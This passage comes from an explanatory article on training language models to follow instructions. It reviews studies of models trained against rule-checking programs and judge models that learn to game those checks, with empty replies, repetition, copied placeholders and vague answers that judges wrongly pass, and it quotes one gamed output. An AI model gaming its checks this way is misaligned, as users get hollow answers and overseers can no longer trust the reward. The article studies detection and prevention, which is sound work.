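The first term measures whether the reply meets the constraints. The second measures how likely the reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. The verifier's reward stands in for only the first term.

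For the grandparents' request, "Banks!" and a clear 100-word explanation both meet the word limit and mention banks, so the first term is the same for both. The second term can separate them, because an assistant asked only to explain blockchain would hardly ever answer "Banks!"

Taken literally, the formula could favour the empty reply. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, so every extra token makes it smaller. There are also countless ways to explain blockchain in 100 words, so any particular explanation is extremely improbable, perhaps more so than "Banks!" Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by using the average log-probability per token, which doesn't fall just because a reply is longer, but this average is only a practical substitute for the second term.

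### Why a likelihood bonus produced repetition

One possible repair is to add this average to the reward, which Yoon and colleagues tried on Qwen3-1.7B. Replies that met at least one constraint earned a bonus, which was larger for replies that were more probable under the starting model given the request alone. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 after training, although the replies' average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, equivalent to a rise in typical token probability from 22% to 51%.

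The model had learned to repeat itself. Language models find repeated text very easy to predict. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an average log-probability of −1.5, and the model then copies it nine times at an average of −0.05. The average for the whole reply is

(20 × −1.5 + 180 × −0.05) / 200 ≈ −0.2,

which looks far better than the original sentence. In the experiment, the average reply grew from 485 tokens to 1,677. Only 18% of the adjacent pairs of tokens were distinct, compared with 71% before training.

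### CALIF's likelihood region

Yoon and colleagues therefore designed CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), which rewards replies for falling within a range of likelihoods. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without. The method then calculates how likely each answer is given the request alone. The answer written under the constraints sets the lower bound, ℓ₀, and the unconstrained answer sets the upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, the reward depends on where a new reply's likelihood, ℓ, falls:

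| Likelihood of the reply | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ < ℓ₀ | The verifier's reward, with no bonus | The reply may answer the request less well than the starting model did |
| ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ | The verifier's reward plus 0.1, if the reply meets at least one constraint | The reply meets constraints and still looks like an answer |
| ℓ > ℓ₁ | 0, even if the reply meets every constraint | The reply is suspiciously predictable and may be repetitive |

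Occasionally the constrained answer is the more likely of the two, so ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁. CALIF then adds no bonus. It gives the ordinary verifier's reward up to ℓ₁ and no reward above it.

A bonus of 0.1 can affect training even though the verifier's reward goes up to 1 and "config" would still receive the full amount. Training compares replies to the same prompt, so when they all meet the constraints, only the bonus distinguishes a real answer from an empty one.

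The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each bound contributes:

| Reward in training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifier plus direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
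| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

Replies shrank without the lower bound, as they had under the verifier alone, and grew longer and worse without the upper bound. Only the full method improved on the starting model in both satisfaction and quality.

Across all five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, while response quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. Training on the verifier alone raised satisfaction by 17.95 points, more than twice CALIF's gain of 7.66. Part of that larger gain came from replies like "config", which a user would not mind losing, but how much can't be determined from the averages.

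CALIF adds little overhead because most training runs already keep a copy of the starting model in memory, and it needs at most one extra pass through that copy per reply. It also inherits the starting model's limits, because likelihood measures whether a reply resembles what that model would generate. A fluent but false account of blockchain could therefore earn the bonus, and a reply much better than the starting model's own answers gets no extra credit for being better.

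### The price of a stronger KL penalty

A simpler remedy is to raise β, which penalizes the model more for moving away from its starting point. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values on Qwen3-1.7B, with the verifier's score as the only reward. Higher values protected response quality. At β = 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but constraint satisfaction had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00.

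This happens because the penalty applies to useful and harmful changes alike. The starting model fails most of these constraints, so a trained model that stays very close to it will fail most of them too.

More training might recover some of the lost gain. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a higher KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance from the starting model, but the model could need more training steps to reach that distance. Yoon and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, so their comparison doesn't test whether more training would help.

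### Adding a second model to the reward

A second model can also assess the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer. A reply that met some of the constraints gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost half a point if it didn't.

They measured the effect with AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares replies to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Training Tülu 3 on the constraints alone lowered its AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 and raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. With the reward model included, its AlpacaEval score was 31.6 after 1,100 training steps, but its IFBench score reached only 30. As with CALIF, preserving answer quality meant losing much of the measured gain in constraint satisfaction.

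*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model told to write a blog post title inside double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A program looks for the brackets, so the model can pass by returning `<<title>>` unchanged. To prevent this, the paper's IntentCheck gives a judge model the reply and the instruction with its strict constraints removed. The judge checks whether the reply does what the instruction asks, follows logically, suits the type of task and is safe. A reply that fails on any of these points gets zero reward, however many constraints it meets.

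To find out whether this worked, Guo and colleagues wrote *trip wires*, instructions that tempt a model to take a shortcut. A program searches the replies for four known tricks:

- copying a placeholder such as `<<title>>` or `[name]`
- filling a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count through repetition, as in "p p p"
- copying section markers without writing the sections

The *hack rate* is the share of trip-wire instructions on which a model uses at least one of these tricks. The reward doesn't include this rate, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid detection.

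When programs alone supplied the reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.74%. One of the resulting replies was to a question about whether a restaurant review was positive or negative. The prompt also required capital letters and italics, and the model answered:

```
IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY
```

Guo and colleagues report that, without IntentCheck, a model reached 90.0% on IFEval while often taking shortcuts. IntentCheck reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. A weaker judge with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well as one with 32 billion.

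Instruction following still improved under IntentCheck. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 rose from 72.64% to 83.73% on IFEval, and from 52.01% to 56.08% on FollowBench, which includes constraints on content and style. IntentCheck was only one cause of these gains, since the full method also selects training instructions of suitable difficulty. Although its FollowBench average rose, the same model fell from 57.6% to 48.8% on the content constraints. The 32-billion-parameter version improved slightly on them.

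The trip wires can detect only the tricks someone has listed. A reply like "config" copies no placeholder and repeats nothing, so they would probably miss it. The true rate of gaming could therefore be higher than 7.60%.

Guo and colleagues also concluded that a KL penalty does not effectively prevent gaming, while Yoon and colleagues found that a strong one does, but with a serious drawback. The two results are compatible, since Guo and colleagues used a β of 0.005, a tenth of the value that restored quality in the later experiment, though the models and training set-ups also differed.

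### Are the low quality ratings fair?

The case against training on the verifier alone depends heavily on response quality, which is also judged by a model. Yoon and colleagues used a grading prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues, under which the judge model gives one score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A single score for such broad qualities leaves their weighting to the judge.

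Depth is a particular problem because the grading prompt defines it as covering the topic thoroughly and in sufficient detail, which could penalise good short answers. One user prompt asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The model trained on the verifier alone wrote that it "is about objects moving at speeds close to the speed of light", then added a pointless sentence about emojis. The first sentence is correct, and some users would need nothing more, but the reply received a 2. The string of five numbers also received a 2, though from a panel of three judges.

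The judge also rates the reply only as an answer to the request, ignoring the constraint. Some IFBench constraints make a good answer look strange, such as requiring every *N*th word to be in French. Others prevent an answer altogether. Although annotators checked that the constraints suited the requests, IFBench's list includes "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", an instruction to repeat the request without answering it, and another to copy a span of words from it. A fourth allows the model only to choose from given options, without explaining its choice. A model that obeys any of these deserves full marks but will probably receive a low quality rating.

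These four constraints are too few to explain the whole decline. If the prompts used all 58 types equally often, about 7% of prompts would use one of the four. Even if quality fell from 10 to 1 on all of those prompts, the average would drop by only about 0.6 points, compared with the 1.55 that Yoon and colleagues found.

A preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the results either. The model that learned to repeat itself wrote the longest replies and received the lowest quality rating. Tülu 3's score also fell by 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, on requests with no added constraints. The judges probably weren't rewarding length alone, but they could still have had a milder bias against good short answers. Human ratings would help settle this, as they did for the summaries in 2017.

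Yoon and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol compare replies directly. It preferred CALIF's reply in 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons and the reply from the model trained on the verifier alone in 222. The rest were ties or cases where the verdict changed with the order of the replies. This result rules out some quirks of the 1–10 scale as an explanation, but the judge is the same, so its preference for detail would affect these comparisons too.

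### Evidence from separate criteria

AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench are more informative because the judge decides on one stated requirement at a time. Yoon and colleagues used nine measures from these benchmarks for each of the five configurations, giving 45 comparisons with the starting models. Training on the verifier alone improved the result in 14 comparisons, and CALIF improved it in 40. The 45 results are not independent, because FollowBench, for example, supplies three measures that summarise the same verdicts in different ways.

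ComplexBench's utility score is closest to the disputed quality rating. It covers whether an answer is useful and factually correct:

| Model | Before training | Verifier only | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 54.9 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 63.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.9 | 50.0 | 58.6 |

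Training on the verifier alone lowered utility in all five configurations. CALIF left it almost unchanged, with small losses in three. Format scores, the category most similar to the training constraints, rose in four configurations under the verifier alone. The models trained this way therefore became better at what the programs checked but less useful in other ways, which supports the quality ratings.

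The loss varied greatly. Qwen3-4B in thinking mode lost less than a point of utility and improved on six of the nine measures, while Qwen3-1.7B without thinking improved on none. Larger models that reason before answering might lose less from this kind of training, but one model is weak evidence, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's five numbers came from a far more capable system.

Yoon and colleagues also tried using the quality rating as part of the reward. They gave Tülu 3 the 0.1 bonus whenever a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rated a reply above its average on the same grading prompt. The trained model's response quality reached 5.43, higher than CALIF's 5.23. But the share of FollowBench replies that met every constraint fell from 65.3% before training to 63.3%, while CALIF raised it to 67.9%.

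## How reliably do judge models decide semantic criteria?

In those experiments, a judge model rated quality with a single number from 1 to 10. Many instruction-following benchmarks instead give the judge a list of yes-or-no criteria and compute the score from its verdicts. Researchers can then compare each verdict with a human label and see where the judge goes wrong.

### From a request to a list of verdicts

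*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a test of judge models, uses one prompt to split a request into constraints and another to grade the reply. Under the first prompt, a model must list every constraint in order of appearance, leave out background material and examples, and invent nothing. Each constraint has to make sense on its own, and requirements that depend on each other stay together. The grandparents' request would probably produce four items: explain blockchain, address the user's grandparents, use at most 120 words, and mention banks.

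Models list constraints well. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised judge in a related project, *IF-CRITIC*. They checked the lists their list-writing model produced for 1,000 test cases and found 99.29% of the constraints and 97.50% of the complete lists correct.

A correct list still leaves out unstated requirements such as "uses no unexplained technical term", which someone has to add.

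The second prompt gives the judge the request, the reply and the list of constraints. For each constraint, the judge copies the wording, explains its reasoning and then gives a verdict. It must pass a reply only if the reply meets every part of the constraint, and must ignore the verdicts on other constraints. For a target length such as "around 100 words", a reply of 90 to 110 words passes.

Other papers set up the judge differently. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, sends the judge one criterion at a time and lets it answer "cannot assess". *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations, shows the judge only the reply and the constraint. With only those, a judge wouldn't know that the explanation is for grandparents, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a technical term.

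### A borderline reply

Suppose the judge has to apply "uses no unexplained technical term" to this reply:

```
A blockchain is a record book that thousands of computers share.
Each computer, called a node, keeps a full copy, so no bank or
other owner can secretly change an old page. Every page carries
a hash, a sort of digital fingerprint, that exposes tampering.
```

The judge first has to find the technical terms, probably "blockchain", "node" and "hash", and then check whether the reply explains each one. "Blockchain" and "node" are easy to check. The reply explains "hash", but a reader who has never heard of a file having a fingerprint may learn little from the explanation.

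One judge could pass the reply because an explanation follows every term, while another could fail it because the last explanation itself needs explaining. The instruction to be strict supports the second verdict, but it doesn't define what counts as an explanation. Even with a rigidity of about 3, the criterion leaves the grader to decide which words are technical and how much explanation is enough.

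The criterion also requires the judge to search the whole reply for terms that should not be there. If the judge misses one, it falsely accepts the reply.

### Judges miss violations

For *IF-RewardBench*, Wen and colleagues collected 842 requests and 6,011 replies from 16 models. They used a benchmark's checking program where it supplied one, and two people judged each of the other replies. The replies met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that passed everything would be right about three quarters of the time.

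To expose such a judge, the results give separate scores for constraints that were met and constraints that were violated. Each is an F1 score, which combines two shares. For violations, precision *P* is the share of the judge's "violated" verdicts that are right, and recall *R* is the share of real violations that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated |
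|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 |

A judge that passed everything would score roughly 0.85 in the first column and 0 in the second. Qwen2.5 72B therefore looks respectable on the constraints that replies met, but it is of little use for finding the ones they broke.

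The *IF-CRITIC* experiments showed the same pattern on four other sets of replies, with 5,335 labelled constraints, 1,275 of them violated. When GPT-4.1 judged one constraint at a time, it scored between 0.88 and 0.93 on constraints that were met but between 0.60 and 0.80 on those that were violated. Zhu's checklist experiment is consistent with this, since nearly all the errors were false acceptances.

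The human graders, who had not helped to create the labels, also found violations harder. Their score of 0.744 is a more sensible target than 1, and Gemini 3 Pro's score was much closer to the human score than to DeepSeek V3.2's. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may have closed more of the gap.

Asking the same judge several times helps only a little. Wen and colleagues measured how well judges ranked replies to the same request, using a correlation that is 1 for the correct order and 0 for an unrelated one. Taking the majority verdict of five attempts raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.484 for GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.296 for Qwen3 32B. More than seven attempts brought no further gain, so most of the remaining error was probably systematic.

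### Counting is a separate weakness

An early version of Wen and colleagues' specialised judge handled most constraints that a program could check but did poorly on length, so they added a counting step when preparing its training data. A language model picked out the text that a length limit applied to, a Python script counted it, and DeepSeek-R1 used the count to revise its verdict.

Leaving out this step lowered the finished judge's average F1 from 0.865 to 0.816, the largest drop from removing any one of the four filtering steps. With it, the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed Gemini 3 Pro on average (0.866 against 0.857), though Gemini was better on two of the four test sets.

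The early judge did badly on word limits, even though a word limit is as rigid as a criterion can be. A rigid criterion leaves no doubt about what it means, but the judge still has to carry out the check. To check a limit of 120 words, it must count reliably, whereas checking whether a reply explains "hash" takes judgement about language, which these models are good at.

### Does rigidity predict accuracy?

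If more rigid criteria leave less to interpretation, judges should generally get them right more often. *IF-RewardBench* supports this. Judges did better on numerical and format constraints than on constraints about style or situation, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. They also fell furthest behind human graders on style and situation. Ambiguity in the criteria can't fully explain that gap, because the human graders faced the same ambiguity.

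Constraints that combined several steps or applied only under some condition were also harder to judge. For example, "If the reply uses a technical term, explain it in the next sentence" is worded quite precisely, but a judge has to work out whether and where it applies.

The *IF-CRITIC* results give indirect support. One of the four test sets, Multi-IF, contains constraints that programs can check, and every judge had a higher F1 for violations there than on the other three. For example, o4-mini scored 0.89 on Multi-IF and between 0.60 and 0.76 on the others. However, Multi-IF replies may also have been easier to grade because they had only one or two constraints each, compared with about four to five in the other sets.

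A third study appears to contradict both. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 individual verdicts and sorted the criteria into 13 types. The table gives the accuracy of four judges on seven of them, with a paraphrased example of each:

| Type of criterion | Example | GPT-4o | Qwen3 235B | o3-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The list runs from oldest to newest | 61.3% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
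| Quantity | Each explanation cites at least three clues | 68.7% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| Required content | Each destination has a suggested length of stay | 72.3% | 77.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% |
| Task completion | Every instance of one phrase is replaced with another | 66.3% | 73.5% | 72.4% | 86.6% |
| Quality | Each sentence has a clear meaning | 72.5% | 74.8% | 75.2% | 83.2% |
| Style and tone | The tone is friendly and engaging throughout | 79.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
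| Persona | The reply sounds like a painfully shy 11-year-old | 72.0% | 71.1% | 77.6% | 81.6% |

GPT-4o was much better at judging tone than at checking whether a list was in order, and the reverse was true of o3-mini. A possible reason is that o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which helps with checking an order or a quantity but may not help with deciding whether a text sounds friendly.

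The table is a poor test of rigidity because of how Pan and colleagues chose their cases. They wanted difficult verdicts, so they had four judges grade every reply and discarded all criteria on which the four agreed. If judges agree on most simple formatting criteria, the formatting criteria that remained are unusually hard. The table therefore compares disputed criteria about order with disputed criteria about tone, and the error rates in ordinary grading could be quite different.

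The labels also have limits. The four judges reassessed each disputed criterion, one at a time. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label, which gave 2,034 easier cases. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' explanations and ruled separately. Pan and colleagues kept the 1,452 harder cases on which those two models agreed. People who checked a sample of 160 labels agreed with 85% of them.

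GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84.4% on the easier cases and 56.0% on the harder ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on criteria met and the accuracy on criteria violated, so guessing scores 50%. The best result on the harder cases was 84.8%, from o3, but o3 had helped to set the labels. Gemini 3 Pro had no part in setting them and reached 83.0%.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole list?

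Grading a whole list of criteria in one pass is cheaper than sending each criterion separately, but Pan and colleagues found that it was much less accurate. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning first, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate criteria and 70.4% with the whole list. Asking for a verdict without an explanation lowered balanced accuracy by about seven points in both cases.

The selection of cases probably exaggerates the first difference. Pan and colleagues began with criteria on which judges had disagreed when grading whole lists, and the easier cases were those on which the judges, including GPT-4.1, agreed once they saw the criteria separately. On the harder cases, GPT-4.1's advantage from seeing criteria separately shrank to about four points.

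In the *IF-CRITIC* tests, where people or programs supplied the labels, it mattered less whether the judge saw the constraints separately or together. GPT-4.1's average F1 was 0.794 with separate constraints and 0.771 with the whole list. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the whole list, by about two points each. Seeing all the constraints together may help a judge that reasons at length understand how they relate, while a judge that answers more directly may mix them up.

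The method still affects how much judges differ from each other. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same replies from a small model. When the judges graded the whole list of criteria at once, without explanations, GPT-5.1 found that the replies met 55% of the criteria, while GPT-4o found that they met 80%. When the judges graded each criterion separately, with explanations, the three figures ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point range is still larger than many gaps between models on a leaderboard.

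### Chemistry exams marked by people

Examiners have long marked student work against yes-or-no criteria, so judge models can be compared with people who know the subject. Rao and Callison-Burch used 1,240 answers to four college chemistry questions. Human graders had marked the answers against 27 criteria. On 819 verdicts set aside for testing, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders 78.0% of the time. Giving the model five marked examples for each criterion raised agreement to 80.7%, with a kappa of 0.59.

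Human graders also disagree with each other. The annotators for *IF-RewardBench* initially agreed on 92% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but part of the judge's disagreement with the chemistry graders could be the kind that also occurs between people.

Agreement between the judge and the graders varied widely, even among criteria that all look verifiable. Kappa was 0.93 for whether a student said that an electron in an inner shell feels a higher core charge. It was −0.39, worse than chance, for whether the student "partially explains" the link between potential energy and ionization energy, and the judge matched the graders on only 5 of 32 answers. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the judge tended to give credit for partial explanations where the graders had not.

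The reason may be that the marking scheme also has a criterion for fully explaining the same link. The highest score any student received equals the sum of all the criteria except the partial one, so the graders seem to have used "partially explains" only for students who had not explained the link fully. A judge that reads the criteria literally would pass a full explanation on both, since it includes a partial one. Another question with a similar pair of criteria had the same problem, and the judge matched the graders on 14 of 31 answers to it.

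If this explanation is right, many of these errors come from the criterion's wording rather than the judge's grasp of chemistry. The graders knew a convention that nobody had written into the criterion. "Uses no unexplained technical term" could rely on a similar unwritten convention if whoever wrote it assumed that a short comparison counts as an explanation.

### Stronger answers, weaker agreement

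Rao and Callison-Burch also compared two judges with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded research reports that three AI systems had written in answer to 65 questions. Researchers had written 931 criteria for these questions and weighted each one as nice to have, supporting or core. The table gives kappa between the two judges:

| System graded | Nice to have | Supporting | Core | All criteria |
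|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Overall, the judges agreed least on the least important criteria. They agreed most about the weakest system, Grok 3 DeepSearch, and least about the strongest, Gemini DeepResearch, especially on its core criteria. A judge can easily fail an answer that leaves out a central finding, but when the answer mentions the finding and explains it loosely, the judge has to decide how much explanation is enough, as with the explanation of "hash".

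Kappa's sensitivity to lopsided verdicts probably explains part of the pattern, since both judges passed the strongest system on more of its criteria. The simple rate of agreement varied less, from 82.9% for the weakest system to 75.4% for the strongest. With only three systems, the link between quality and agreement is tentative. *IF-RewardBench* offers some support, because judges ranked replies from stronger models less accurately when measured against human labels. But those replies were probably also more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

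The two judges disagreed on 21.5% of verdicts, and in three quarters of these cases Gemini 3 Flash passed the criterion while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria that called for critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for criteria about listing items or depth. The rate was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria that included a quantity, but that group had only 30 verdicts.

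### Agreement as a test of subjectivity

Canaverde and colleagues extracted constraints from real conversations with chatbots, then used agreement between judges to filter out subjective ones such as "Write a creative response". They paired each constraint with 100 tasks, had small models write replies, and asked three judges whether each reply met the constraint. They kept a constraint if all three judges gave the same verdict in at least 70% of the tasks. After this and other filters, 1,446 constraints remained.

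The test is cheap to run and needs no human labels. It can identify constraints that these judges apply inconsistently, which is useful when one of the judges will later do the grading, as in SEQUOR.

Passing the test doesn't make a constraint objective. "All responses must be snarky" survived the filters, although people could easily disagree about what is snarky. The three judges may simply share a taste. The threshold also makes no correction for chance. If nearly every reply meets a constraint and each judge independently passes 90% of replies at random, all three will agree with probability

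0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73,

which is enough to keep the constraint. Kappa would expose this, because it would be close to zero.

Canaverde and colleagues checked correctness separately. For 500 pairs of one constraint and one task, they asked two stronger models to write one reply that met the constraint and one that broke it. GPT-oss-120b, the judge they chose for the benchmark, correctly classified 98.8% of the replies meant to break the constraint and 88.3% of those meant to meet it.

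This reverses the pattern in the other studies, where judges were worse at finding violations, probably because the replies were produced differently. A model told to break "uses no unexplained technical term" can fill its answer with hash functions and consensus protocols, which any judge will notice. The violations in IF-RewardBench came from models that were trying to comply, so they are more likely to resemble the single doubtful explanation of "hash". Some of the apparent false rejections in SEQUOR may also be correct verdicts, because Canaverde and colleagues checked only a subset of the replies to confirm that the writing models had followed their instructions.

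## How do models trained on semantic criteria game them?

A judge model would fail a one-word reply like "config" on almost any semantic criterion, so a model trained against a judge has to raise its score in subtler ways, such as explaining "hash" just well enough to pass.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

The normalised weighted sum needs one addition for training, because many rubrics also list things that a reply should not do. These criteria have negative weights, and a reply earns their weight by avoiding them. With verdicts *s*ₖ and weights *w*ₖ as before,

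reward = (sum of *w*ₖ*s*ₖ over positive criteria + sum of |*w*ₖ|(1 − *s*ₖ) over negative criteria) / sum of all |*w*ₖ|.

Suppose a rubric for the grandparents' request has three criteria, and the model writes two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Explains why nobody can secretly change an old entry" | +5 | True: 5 | True: 5 |
| "Compares a blockchain with a bank's own records" | +3 | False: 0 | True: 3 |
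| "Claims that a blockchain makes fraud impossible" | −2 | False: 2 | True: 0 |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 8/10 = 0.8 |

Reply B gets the higher reward even though it tells the grandparents something false. Training then converts each reward into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly it pushes the model toward or away from that reply:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

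If the group held only these two replies, their advantages would be −1 and +1, so a 0.1 lead in reward would push the model toward the reply with the false claim as strongly as a lead of 1. Real groups are larger, often 16 replies.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, were among the first to train models this way. They took about 40,000 medical and scientific questions with reference answers and had a language model turn each answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. Compared with training on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, training on rubrics gave a relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. The gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. That test has fixed answers, so fooling a judge can hardly explain the gain there.

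In the best variant, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted formula. Much of the benefit also came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, the trained model scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge rated replies unaided, 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric based on one.

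### Verdicts that a stronger panel rejects

Reward can rise during training because the model's replies improve or because the judge makes more errors in the model's favor. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart. They looked for errors that models learned to exploit in ordinary judges, whereas Wang and colleagues planted biases in theirs.

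They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters four times, twice on medical and twice on scientific questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same replies against the same rubrics, but its verdicts had no effect on training. On replies from the untrained model, the two verifiers compared with the panel's majority as follows:

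| Verifier | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

To see what training did with these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the model every 25 training steps on 300 prompts per field. They looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the verifier had failed at the previous test and now passed. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

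exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits.

Suppose the verifier newly credits a reply with three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel judges reject the one weighted 3. The rate is 3/10, or 30%. If one judge had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero, because the measure counts a verdict as wrong only when all three judges reject it.

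Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better when trained on the medical questions under GPT-4o-mini. Their rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The starting level is weak evidence of gaming. Verdicts that have just changed from fail to pass are more likely than most to be borderline, so some would be wrong even if the model had learned no tricks. The rise is better evidence, though it could be partly because the model was running out of real improvements.

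The panel's scores suggest that the later part of training with the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, harmed the model. In the medical run, the reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, the model's score climbed from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model still finished above its starting point on both measures, though its final HealthBench score was below the 31.6% reached with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier.

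The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers labelled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored just over 80 in both fields, within the panel's range, so some of the new credits that the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs could be disagreements between equally good judges. GPT-4o-mini scored clearly lower, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

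### Three recurring mistakes

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 new credits. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the verifier had gone wrong each time, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples here are invented:

| The verifier's mistake | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Says that many computers hold copies and that they must agree on each new entry" | "Thousands of computers each keep a copy." |
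| It credits something the reply never states | 34.6% | "States that no single bank controls the record" | "Everyone on the network shares one record." |
| It accepts a related claim | 29.4% | "Explains that a change to an old entry would be noticed" | "Clever codes keep your details private." |

All three replies are on the right subject, and a reader who already understands blockchain could fill in what is missing, but the grandparents could not. The verifiers were supposed to fail any criterion that a reply did not fully meet, so their instructions did cover the first mistake.

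GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that training produces more of the same errors rather than new kinds. But the sorting could hide some change, because GPT-5.4 had to describe each error without mentioning the content of the reply. A new trick that depended on medical wording would probably have been put in one of the three existing groups.

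### Correct verdicts on an incomplete rubric

To look for gaps in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel compare its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

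| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

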